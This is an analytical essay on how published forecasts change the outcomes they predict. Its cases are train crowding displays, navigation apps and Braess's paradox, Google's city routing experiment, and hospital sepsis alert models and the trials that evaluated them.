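If a quarter of passengers respond to the screen, the two cars are nearly equally full. If half respond, the fuller car holds 75 people on average, which is worse than with no screen. If everyone responds, one car is always empty. The screen is always right about the previous train, but as in the earlier example of strong reactions to a published load, the problem comes from using the last result as the next forecast.

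The best response rate is lower in this example than in the Stockholm simulation because passengers in the example ignore the effort of walking and all move at the same signal. Passengers who weigh the extra walk against the extra space respond more gradually, which makes the swings smaller.

*Simulating the effects of real-time crowding information in public transport networks*, an earlier simulation of a small network, also found that performance worsened when everyone had the information. Averaging over several recent vehicles gave more accurate readings than using only the latest one. But averaging doesn't always stop the swings. If half the passengers respond in the example above, a screen that averages the last two trains would produce a repeating cycle of front-car loads of 35, 35 and 85.

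The Warsaw model avoided this reversal, probably because its passengers could see how full each approaching bus was. The model also updated each bus's reading at every stop, so people further along the line could see the effect of earlier passengers' choices.

### Forecasts that include the response

An operator can instead try to predict passengers' reaction before publishing a forecast. *Predictive decision support platform and its application in crowding prediction* (Noursalehi, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2021) presents a system that forecasts crowding on trains and platforms and accounts for passengers' response to the forecast. Peftitsi and colleagues describe its method as a search for a fixed point, a forecast that comes true once published, like the crossing on Simon's curve.

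The system's messages have three levels, based on how likely a passenger is to get on. An earlier version, tested on a model of the London Underground, called them "guaranteed", "likely" and "unlikely". Suppose that 130 people are waiting for a train with 100 free places, and that "likely" means a chance of at least 90% but less than certainty. The calculation could then run as follows:

1. **Predict the loads.** If nobody changes plans, 130 people compete for 100 places. Each has a 77% chance of boarding, so the first draft of the message is "unlikely".
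2. **Predict the reactions.** The model estimates that 50 people would wait for a later train if they saw "unlikely", 25 if they saw "likely" and none if they saw "guaranteed".
3. **Recompute.** After "unlikely", only 80 people would try to board and all of them would fit, so the message would be wrong. "Guaranteed" would bring back all 130 and also be wrong. After "likely", 105 people would try for the 100 places, and each would have a 95% chance.
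4. **Publish.** "Likely" is the only message that comes true, so the operator displays it. It also has to add the 25 people who wait to its forecast for the next train.

As with election forecasts, there may be no message that would come true once passengers respond to it. Reporting crowding in broad levels makes this more likely. In the two-car example, if half the passengers respond, calling either car the emptier one would fill it. An app could avoid this by directing only some of its users to the rear car, but it would then be giving advice instead of a forecast.

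Step 2 is the weak point. If only 5 people wait after seeing "likely", instead of 25, 125 people compete for the 100 places and the chance of boarding drops to 80%. Relying on survey answers would tend to cause this error, because people seem to overstate their willingness to wait. An operator can correct its estimates by recording what it displayed and how many people then boarded, as long as it varies the message under similar conditions. Noursalehi and colleagues found in a case study that such forecasts could reduce the number of people left behind and make better use of the trains' capacity, but the results on a real platform depend on how accurately the operator estimates passengers' responses.

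### Delhi's coach displays

Operators are installing crowding displays without waiting for better evidence. In October 2026 the Delhi Metro introduced them on its Pink Line, as Daily Pioneer's *Pink Line commuters can now check coach crowding before boarding* (2026) reports. Load sensors weigh each of a train's six coaches, and shortly before the train arrives, platform screens show how full each coach is. The Magenta Line has had the same system since 2022, and the operator says it helped passengers spread out more evenly.

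Daily Pioneer gives no figures for that improvement and mentions no study of the new screens. Evenly filled coaches wouldn't by themselves show that the screens worked, since passengers may have spread out for other reasons. But the sensors already collect most of the data that a proper test would need. The operator could run a switchback experiment, turning the screens on and off across the line in randomly chosen periods, and compare how evenly the coaches filled with and without them. If the sensors kept recording while the screens were off, the data would also show how passengers board without crowding information.

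## Navigation apps and road traffic

A navigation app picks a route for each driver, whereas a crowding screen only shows passengers how full a train is. The phones that receive the app's advice also report how fast traffic moves afterwards, so the company that runs the app can measure how its advice affects traffic across a whole city. Google did this in an experiment published in 2026. Most of the other evidence comes from simulations, as it does for trains.

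### From phone to route and back

Phones running Google Maps report their position and speed. Google Maps combines these live reports with historical data, some of it from governments, to predict traffic, according to *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* (Wang, 2026). The app adds up the predicted times along each possible route and recommends the fastest, or one close to it. Drivers who follow the recommendation add cars to some roads and take them off others, which changes the speeds that phones then report.

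Many navigation app predictions are self-negating. Drivers jam the side street that the app rates fastest, and a highway marked red clears sooner because some drivers leave it. New speed reports can correct the forecast within minutes, but the cars already on the side street are stuck there. On a forty-minute trip, the app also has to predict speeds on roads that the driver will reach only after many other people have responded to the same information.

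Drivers in Scotland followed Google Maps onto a single-track country road after it wrongly marked the A9, a main road, as closed. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents of three Perthshire villages could no longer leave home. Such an error can take time to appear in the data, because drivers who avoid a road send no speed reports from it.

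Accurate information can cause the same trouble. In 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents couldn't get out of their driveways. *Algorithmic Navigation Reduces Route Diversity and Amplifies Emissions Inequality in Cities*, by Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, describes this case and a similar one in October 2024, when travellers following Google Maps around highway queues got stuck in villages in the Italian mountains. These cases are good evidence that people who live on side streets can end up much worse off. They are weaker evidence about traffic as a whole, because the drivers who stayed on the highway may have benefited, and neither case includes an estimate of how long the same trips would have taken without the apps.

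### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every trip slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow stretch carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and everyone's trip takes 65 minutes.

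The city then opens a link between the two narrow stretches, so short that crossing it takes no time. Drivers can now use both narrow stretches and skip both wide ones. The first driver to do this needs only 40 minutes. Others follow, and once all 4,000 do, each narrow stretch takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. Nobody goes back to an old route, because that would take 85 minutes.

Transport researchers call this pattern a user equilibrium, or Wardrop equilibrium, meaning that no driver can save time by switching routes if the others stay on theirs. The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time. Here, 500 drivers would take the link and travel for 45 minutes, while 3,500 would stay on the old routes and travel for 67.5 minutes. The average would be 64.7 minutes. To produce this pattern, an app would have to keep 3,500 drivers off a route 22.5 minutes faster than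 theirs.

An app that predicted 80 minutes for everyone would be exactly right every day, like the published load of 0.8 in the crowded-train example. But every driver's trip would take 15 minutes longer than it did before the link opened, and the app's developers would have no data from mornings when most drivers avoided the link.

Drivers consider only their own travel time. When 4,000 cars use a narrow stretch, one more car delays each of them by a hundredth of a minute, or 40 minutes in total. An app could account for this delay by doubling the time of the narrow stretches when it ranks routes. At the system optimum, the route over the link would then score 90 (twice 45), and so would each old route (twice 22.5, plus 45), so drivers who chose by this score would have no reason to switch routes.

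A navigation app can have the same effect as a new road if it reveals a shortcut that only its users know. Suppose the link has always existed, app users take it, and everyone else splits evenly between the old routes:

| Share of drivers using the app | Trip for app users (minutes) | Trip for others (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 65 | 65 |
| 12.5% | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
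| 25% | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 50% | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 100% | 80 | – | 80 |

The app helps traffic slightly until a quarter of drivers use it and harms it after that. But app users are always faster than the drivers who don't use it. When half of drivers use the app, they arrive 15 minutes sooner than the rest. A study comparing the two groups on the same morning would therefore suggest that the app saves a lot of time, even though it makes the average trip 2.5 minutes longer. App users' choices lengthen everyone else's trip, an effect called interference, and the comparison counts that added time as a benefit of the app.

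Toso, Frasca and Kibangou's *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) describes earlier work on this effect in more general models. In this "informational Braess' paradox", telling drivers about more routes can raise total travel time. The loss was greatest when every driver knew every route.

### How many app users are too many?

An app may help more in a real city with thousands of intersections than in a diagram with four roads. To test this, modellers simulate a city's road network with realistic trips and vary the share of drivers who follow an app.

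One such simulation covered a part of Fremont, California, where commuters leave Interstate 680 for local streets. It modelled about 130,000 vehicles between 2 and 8 p.m. Some drivers kept to fixed routes, while the others could reroute mid-trip using travel times updated every minute. Traffic flowed best when 30% to 60% of drivers rerouted, and worst at 0%, 90% and 100%. Delays and queues improved the most. Average speed barely changed, because many residential streets were uncongested in every scenario.

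The modellers gave drivers without an app fixed routes from an equilibrium calculation, as if those drivers already knew the area and its usual traffic well. Real drivers probably know less, so moderate app use might help more than it did in the simulation. At high levels of use, the flexible drivers tried more and more local roads, congesting streets that had been clear, much as happened in Leonia.

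In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) used recommendations from real services instead of an idealised app. They built morning-peak trips in Florence, Milan and Rome from the GPS records of private cars, and requested a route for each trip from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They then raised the share of cars following one service from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, running each step ten times with a different selection of cars following the service. They mainly measured carbon dioxide emissions, which rise with stop-and-go driving, and route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one car used.

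In light traffic the services mostly cut emissions, and cut them further as more drivers joined. In heavy traffic the results were less favourable:

| City | Fall in road segments used, at full adoption | Adoption level with the lowest emissions | Main roads' share of emissions, from no adoption to full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12% to 14% | 70% to 80% | 18% to 36% |
| Milan | 4% to 7% | 60% to 100%, depending on the service | 10% to 26% |
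| Rome | 10% to 14% | 20% to 70%, depending on the service | 26% to 34% |

In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19% to 22% when everyone used them, and the simulation found no harmful level of use for either service. In Rome, four of the six services produced more emissions as use grew than if nobody had used an app, with Bing Maps the worst at 9.1% more. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on where the services send traffic. In Florence they moved cars to a moderately busy main road, while in Rome they moved them to roads that were already full. TomTom's eco-routing, which tries to save fuel on each trip, followed the same pattern because congestion cancels the fuel savings when too many drivers take the same road.

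To remove the influence of Italian cities' street plans, the researchers repeated the exercise on a square grid. When all cars travelled between the same two points, they converged on fewer roads as adoption rose, but emissions kept falling. When a second stream of cars crossed the first in the middle of the grid, emissions stopped falling at high adoption. So concentrating traffic on fewer roads was harmful only where streams of cars met.

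To simulate drivers without the app, the modellers multiplied the travel time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5, then had these drivers follow the route that was fastest by the altered times. These drivers could therefore make some large mistakes, and part of the benefit at low adoption may come from correcting them, though the results were similar with upper limits of 3 and 7.

The other assumption is that recommendations stay the same when a recommended road jams. They do so in the simulation because Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so that the services would use typical traffic instead of that day's accidents and roadworks. They expect the full feedback loop to make the concentration worse. But live data might instead reduce the concentration, because an app would detect the jam and send later drivers elsewhere, possibly onto side streets. The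 lack of such rerouting could explain why their simulated traffic moves to highways and main roads, while the complaints in Leonia were about narrow ones.

### When some of the traffic can't get through

Toso and colleagues did include live feedback, but in a much simpler network of two roads between the same two places. The short road can carry 900 cars an hour, and the longer one 1,800. Drivers without the app choose by habit, and a third of them take the short road. In the busier of two scenarios, 2,100 cars arrive each hour, 600 fewer than the two roads can carry together.

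Without the app, 693 cars an hour take the short road out of habit. The app shows that this road is faster, and if users follow the app strictly, each percentage point of adoption moves another 14 cars an hour onto it. At about 15% adoption, the short road is full. App users keep heading for it because driving along it still takes less time than driving along the longer road, and the cars that don't fit wait at the entrance. Toso and colleagues call this partial demand transfer, since only part of the traffic gets through. Their formulas imply that above roughly 42% adoption, about 1,285 cars an hour try to enter the short road and 385 of them can't get in, while the longer road runs at less than half its capacity.

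The 15% figure depends on heavy demand and on drivers who follow the app strictly. Below about 1,715 cars an hour, the short road never overflows. At 1,500 cars an hour, with drivers who follow the app strictly, average travel time is lowest when 27.5% use the app and slightly higher beyond that. At 2,100 cars an hour, with drivers who follow it only loosely, the short road overflows only when nearly everyone has the app.

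The result also depends on what the app measures. In the model, the app's travel times cover the two roads but not the queue at the entrance. An app that counted the wait would start sending drivers along the longer road, and much of the surplus would disappear. Toso and colleagues checked their result in a simulator that tracks individual cars. High adoption again filled the short road and held up traffic behind it, but the queue levelled off instead of growing without limit.

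These simulations don't establish a safe level of app use. Their thresholds range from 15% to none at all, and they define an "app user" differently. In the Fremont simulation, app users reconsider their route every minute, while in the Rome simulation they pick a route once and keep to it. The models also need a rule for how drivers respond to information, and a rule fitted to people may not suit AI agents, which chose roads differently from people in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026). The simulations do give good reason to doubt that a benefit measured among a few users will grow in proportion as more people join.

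### Google's simulation of Salt Lake City

Google's own estimate of its app's effects also comes from a simulation. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) modelled a region of Salt Lake City on a representative day in December 2020, with 82,500 to 137,000 trips an hour. In the baseline, cars followed routes from the location histories of Google users. For each hour, the researchers then picked cars at random, as many as there were drivers who had requested directions from Google Maps, and gave them the fastest route in the simulated traffic. These cars saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions. Those whose route changed saved an average of 12.5% and 3.4%.

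The comparison is better than one between app users and other drivers because it follows the same cars in both scenarios, so it includes any delay they cause one another. But it measures savings only for the cars that received a route. In the Braess example at 50% adoption, the same method would show app users saving 5 minutes out of 65, or nearly 8%, and would miss the 10 minutes that everyone else lost.

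There is no sign that anything so bad happened in Salt Lake City. Traffic was light because of the pandemic, and the rerouted cars also drove slightly shorter distances, which leaves more road space for other drivers. Some baseline drivers may already have been using a navigation app, in which case the study understates the benefit. Arora and colleagues expect larger savings as congestion returns. They may be right about the app's users, but the simulations of Rome suggest the opposite for traffic as a whole when adoption is high.

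The model also reproduced the city's traffic only roughly. Its trip times differed from those in Google's navigation records by about 17% in the late morning and 25% in the late afternoon, on a standard measure of error. Both scenarios share many of these errors, so some cancel out when the two are compared, but the 6.5% saving is still small relative to the errors.

### The ten-city experiment

Cornacchia and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily test such effects on real roads, because a company would see only its own users, traffic differs from day to day, and a large trial would need drivers' consent. Google's researchers nevertheless ran a test by changing the routing rules of Google Maps in ten US cities, including Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta and Seattle. They published the results in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), written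 by two Google engineers, describes the work.

For each city, the researchers chose roughly 100 road segments with a history of bottlenecks or heavy traffic at peak times. They penalized those segments in the routing algorithm, a cruder version of doubling the narrow stretches in Braess's network. The app then recommended other routes only if they took about as long and used similar types of road. Requiring similar roads presumably helps to keep highway traffic out of places like Leonia. The penalties changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of the trips that Google observed.

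Over six months, the researchers alternated from day to day between the new rule and the ordinary one. Each rule applied to the entire city, so they could count gains and losses for drivers who had never opened the app. Li, Johari and Kuang (2023) explain in *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* that this approach, called a switchback design, helps account for the way users affect one another through congestion.

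On days with the new rule, speeds on the targeted segments were about 2% higher, and fuel use per unit of distance there was 0.5% to 1% lower. Across all the segments that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. A ten-minute drive would be only about 12 seconds shorter on the targeted segments, and about 2 seconds shorter on the average affected segment.

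Travel times fell by 0.7%, according to the news site SFGate, as quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). The effect was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways and highway speeds rose by about 4.6%. Michael Manville, a professor of urban planning who took no part in the work, called it "a pretty nice empirical illustration of a longstanding idea".

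Moving a few trips to slightly worse routes made the affected roads faster on average. That could not have happened if sending each driver the fastest way already gave the best traffic overall, so this is the best evidence here of a gap between individual and system-wide routing on real roads. The gain was small, but so was the change in routing. In a simulation of the morning peak in five cities, a central scheme achieved significant savings even when it gave only moderate weight to the common good, which suggests that an app could achieve larger gains without asking every driver to take a worse route.

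The experiment compared two versions of Google Maps. Drivers could use the app throughout the trial, so the results can't show whether cities would have better or worse traffic without it. The Salt Lake City study addressed that question, but only for the app's users and only in a simulation. The two results can't be added together because 6.5% is the time saved by drivers who received a route, while 0.35% is the change in speed on roads that everyone shares.

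Google's account gives no figure for how much time the rerouted drivers lost, and its results are averages over many roads. In Atlanta, the new rule moved traffic from the central highway to a larger number of roads around the edge of the city. Arora and Kreidieh write that such roads kept higher average speeds even with more cars on them. People who live beside those roads, however, may care more about the number of cars than about their speed.

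The environmental benefit is also uncertain. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that carbon dioxide emissions could fall by thousands of tons per city per year. SFGate reports a total of about 1,000 metric tons a year, roughly what 200 vehicles emit. Even the higher figure would be a small share of emissions in a city with millions of cars.

A trial that changes the rule every day measures drivers' immediate response. If roads stayed clearer for months, people might start driving more and fill them again, which transport researchers call induced demand. An increase that took weeks to develop would affect both kinds of day and would hardly show in the difference between them. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author from the University of California, Berkeley, told SFGate that "you cannot be too successful" because of induced demand, and that the team had deliberately kept the changes small.

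A permanent version could also swing back and forth, as retrained forecasts can, because Google chose the segments from records of past congestion. If developers updated the list from newer records, they might drop the segments that the rule had relieved, and the app would send traffic back to those segments. To avoid this, they would have to estimate how busy each segment would be under the ordinary rule, perhaps by using that rule on a few days each month.

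Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the cities or the drivers it rerouted. The new routes took about as long as the old ones, but a more ambitious scheme would depend on drivers accepting longer routes. In 2020, van Essen and colleagues reported that 88% of drivers followed advice to take their usual route, but only 31% followed advice to take a detour for the benefit of others.

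## Sepsis alerts and their effect on patients

Google could test its routing rule by switching it on and off from day to day and measuring the traffic. Hospitals have rarely tested sepsis alerts so directly, although hundreds of US hospitals use them. Most studies measure how accurately an alert predicts sepsis, and far fewer measure whether it improves patients' outcomes.

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to an infection makes the patient's organs start to fail. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and speed seems to matter. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But early sepsis is hard to recognise, because fever and a fast heartbeat have many other causes. A hospital that treated everyone with these signs would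 give many people unnecessary antibiotics.

### How an alert reaches a patient

Researchers have argued most about the alert from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records. The company released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model turns the data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of six or more triggered an alert. For the alert to help, a clinician had to notice it, examine the patient and order antibiotics, and a nurse had to give them early enough.

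This chain can break at any point. The score may rise only after the doctor has ordered treatment. Staff may stop reading alerts that are usually wrong. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of them in 2023. An alert can save little time in a hospital that already treats sepsis within the hour.

If every step works, the alert can be self-negating. Antibiotics stop the infection before it causes organ failure, so the predicted sepsis doesn't occur and the model looks wrong when somebody later checks it, as *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* explains. An alert can also be self-fulfilling in the patient's record. Under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. If a doctor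 does both because of an alert, a patient with some other organ problem may be recorded as having sepsis.

### A score that followed the doctors

Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model sent alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Patients who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of their stay.

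Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. His team used criteria closer to those of US public health agencies and excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Epic replied that its critics used a less widely accepted definition.

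The Michigan team also excluded hospitalisations in which the model could have sent staff an alert, since treatment prompted by an alert might have changed the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* points out that a low AUC after deployment can be a sign of success, as with the tutored students, and suggests that this changes how to interpret the Michigan finding. The general point is right, but it can't explain much of the low Michigan AUC of 0.63 if the patients used to calculate it were not eligible for alerts.

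Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested whether version 1's predictions gave doctors any information they didn't already have. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They evaluated the model three times, each time using less of the record. The strictest test used only data recorded before the clinicians' first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how ill a patient is).

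| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the clinicians' first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at 2:00 and order a culture and antibiotics. The score, which uses antibiotics as an input, jumps at 2:20, and a test result at 3:00 shows that the patient meets the criteria. An evaluator who compares the score only with the 3:00 diagnosis will conclude that the model gave 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the score jumped.

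Accounts of this study often misread the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an AUC of 0.62 as being correct 62% of the time, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* treats 0.87 as the share of high-risk patients the model identified. At Michigan's alert threshold, the model flagged 38% of sepsis cases before the sepsis criteria were met. For every 1,000 hospitalisations, it would have flagged about 230 patients, including 19 of the 49 with sepsis.

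The fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 probably overstates how much the model relied on the doctors, because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The method may also have contributed to the fall, because it used each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within five hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had far more chances of a high score. Still, a score that ranks patients no better than chance doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet thought of sepsis.

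A 2023 study from a different health system reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers wrote that the model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. The model was also slower than two older checklists and missed more cases.

### Version 2

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses decision trees and can be trained on each health system's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the clinicians' first order. More than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1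 in August 2025, so results for that version remain relevant.

Version 2 is clearly better, but comparing its 0.92 with the 0.62 from Michigan exaggerates the improvement. Version 1 scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits where version 2 scored 0.92. The new study included emergency patients, many of whom soon go home and are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' data from the Mass General Brigham hospitals, version 2 had an AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 across all patients, two-thirds of whom went home from the emergency department, but 0.75 among patients admitted through that department.

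Feedback may also have affected the results, because Wong and colleagues collected their data while version 2 was sending alerts. Those alerts may have led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, creating recorded cases that matched the predictions. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed at their earlier level and all four systems had already been using version 1's alerts. This is reassuring, but the rates could also have stayed steady if the alerts prevented some cases and added others.

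Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently, so that nobody saw its predictions. Across 198,494 visits in 2024, version 2 reached an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, excluding scores made after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference. Excluding scores made after the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75, so the model may still pick up some of the doctors' suspicion. A second accuracy measure, which depends on how common sepsis is, went up, so the mix of patients may have changed as well.

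False alarms remain common. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients never developed sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers evaluate a model using each patient's highest score. This can make the model look better. When Wong and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each score later in the stay, the AUC fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.72–0.83. The lower figures better reflect what a nurse can infer from a single alert.

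### Trials that switched the alert on for some patients

The best evidence that Epic's alert has helped patients comes from the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. From August to December 2019, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned patients to have version 1's alerts either shown to their clinicians or recorded silently. They analysed 598 patients with sepsis. According to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, the 285 patients in the group with visible alerts received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, against 3.0 hours for the other 313. Over the next 28 days, the group with visible alerts spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 for the other group. Epic (2021) said that excessive treatment did not increase.

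Each alert in the trial also went to a pharmacist, who could help choose the drug and get it ready quickly, so the pharmacist may account for much of the gain. The trial was also small and took place in one department. The same staff presumably treated both groups, and what they learned from the alerts could have changed how they treated everyone, which would hide part of the benefit. Counting only patients with sepsis could also have biased the result. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose milder cases, the alert group would have looked healthier for that reason alone. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech* reports that the trial stopped after five months because the team thought it would be unethical to keep withholding the alerts.

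Two later trials of other alerts found smaller effects. One, at a Thai hospital, randomised groups of patients instead of individuals and compared 256 sepsis patients with an alert to 318 without. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 68.4% of patients with an alert received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of those without. The median wait was 46 minutes with an alert and 50 without, perhaps because the hospital was already fast. The alert shortened the wait by much less than the roughly 40 minutes in Cleveland, even though its model had an AUC of 0.93, much higher than any independent estimate for version 1 before sepsis onset at Michigan.

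Scott and colleagues tested an alert that predicted septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. They used a stepped-wedge trial, in which sites switch on the alert one after another in random order. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that the alert made almost no difference to the main outcome, the share of patients who received early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%). It made no material difference to shock or the time to antibiotics either.

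A comparison of Epic's alert with an older rule shows why the choice of control group matters. One site in a health system introduced Epic's model along with a "sepsis navigator", a member of staff who follows up on alerts. Other sites kept an alert based on SIRS, a simple checklist that includes temperature and heart rate. After adjustment, the first site gave antibiotics 2.87 hours sooner than it had in the past. But it was no faster than the checklist sites during the same period. Either all the sites had sped up, or the first one had been slow and caught up. The study doesn't show that Epic's model beats the checklist in either case, though researchers would have reported a large success if they had only compared the first site with its own past.

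### Lower mortality without random assignment

The most impressive claims about survival come from non-randomised studies. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, an alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, while it monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when confirmation came later or not at all.

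However, clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly. They may have been slower with patients whose other illnesses masked the sepsis, and those illnesses could also have made death more likely. A busy ward could also have been slow both to answer alerts and to provide other care. Adjustment can account only for differences that appear in the record. Because TREWS flagged every patient in the comparison, the result concerns the value of a prompt response and doesn't show how many patients would have died in the same hospitals without TREWS.

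Researchers at UC San Diego compared outcomes before and after two emergency departments began using COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that sends sepsis alerts to nurses. The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, from 705 days before the alerts began to 145 days after. The researchers used the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the alerts. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of tests and treatments rose by 5 percentage points.

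The fall in mortality seems large relative to the rise in full treatment. For every 100 patients, about five more received full treatment and about two fewer died, so if the whole benefit came through those five, full treatment would have had to save nearly two of them. Some of the benefit may have come from other patients receiving the same care sooner. But the first period also covered almost two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the second began in December 2022, when hospitals were under different pressures. The alerts could also have changed which patients were diagnosed with sepsis. If they led doctors to identify a fifth more patients as having sepsis, all of them mild cases who survived, mortality would fall by about 1.9 points even if no lives were saved. A less extreme shift would still inflate the result. An effect near the bottom of the confidence interval is therefore more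 plausible than one near the middle.

*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* has the same weakness to a greater degree. It reports that intensive-care admissions fell from 34.4% to 30.4% of sepsis patients, but its two periods together run from 2011 to 2024, and much else in the hospital could have changed in that time.

### The 2026 preprint

The largest estimated benefit for Epic's model comes from *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint about one health system's inpatients. Clinicians there could see the model's scores from 21 August 2024. The study compares 14,254 hospital encounters between then and 26 December with 86,884 from the preceding 14 months or so. Its authors trained models on the earlier period to estimate what would have happened later without the alert:

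| Outcome | Expected without the alert | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged hospital stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Received antibiotics | 47.04% | 43.52% |

Recorded sepsis also became less common. The fall in mortality is so large that it is hard to believe the alert caused all of these changes, even though early treatment could have stopped infections from turning into sepsis and low scores could have reassured doctors enough to hold back antibiotics. The fall amounts to about 87 deaths. Suppose that a tenth of the patients had sepsis, as among those whom Dutta and colleagues saw admitted through the emergency department, and that 12% of these died, the highest rate at the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied. There would then have been about 170 sepsis deaths with the alert in use, and it would have had to prevent roughly a third of the sepsis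 deaths that would have occurred without it, twice the reduction estimated for COMPOSER.

The difference in season could also explain the results. The earlier period included a full winter, while the later one ended on 26 December and so missed January to March, when respiratory infections are usually common. Fewer infections would mean fewer antibiotics, sepsis cases and deaths, whatever the alert did. Antibiotic use and sepsis counts would also tend to fall together if the hospitals had tightened their prescribing rules, because a definition such as Sepsis-3 counts only patients who received antibiotics. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, sepsis rates didn't change when version 2 was introduced.

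The study's patient numbers are also odd, falling from about 195 encounters a day before the change to about 111 a day after it. A hospital system doesn't normally lose over two-fifths of its inpatients in a few months, so the study may cover different wards or use different inclusion rules for the two periods. For example, if the later data left out patients who were still in hospital at the end of December, they would be missing some of the longest stays and some of the deaths.

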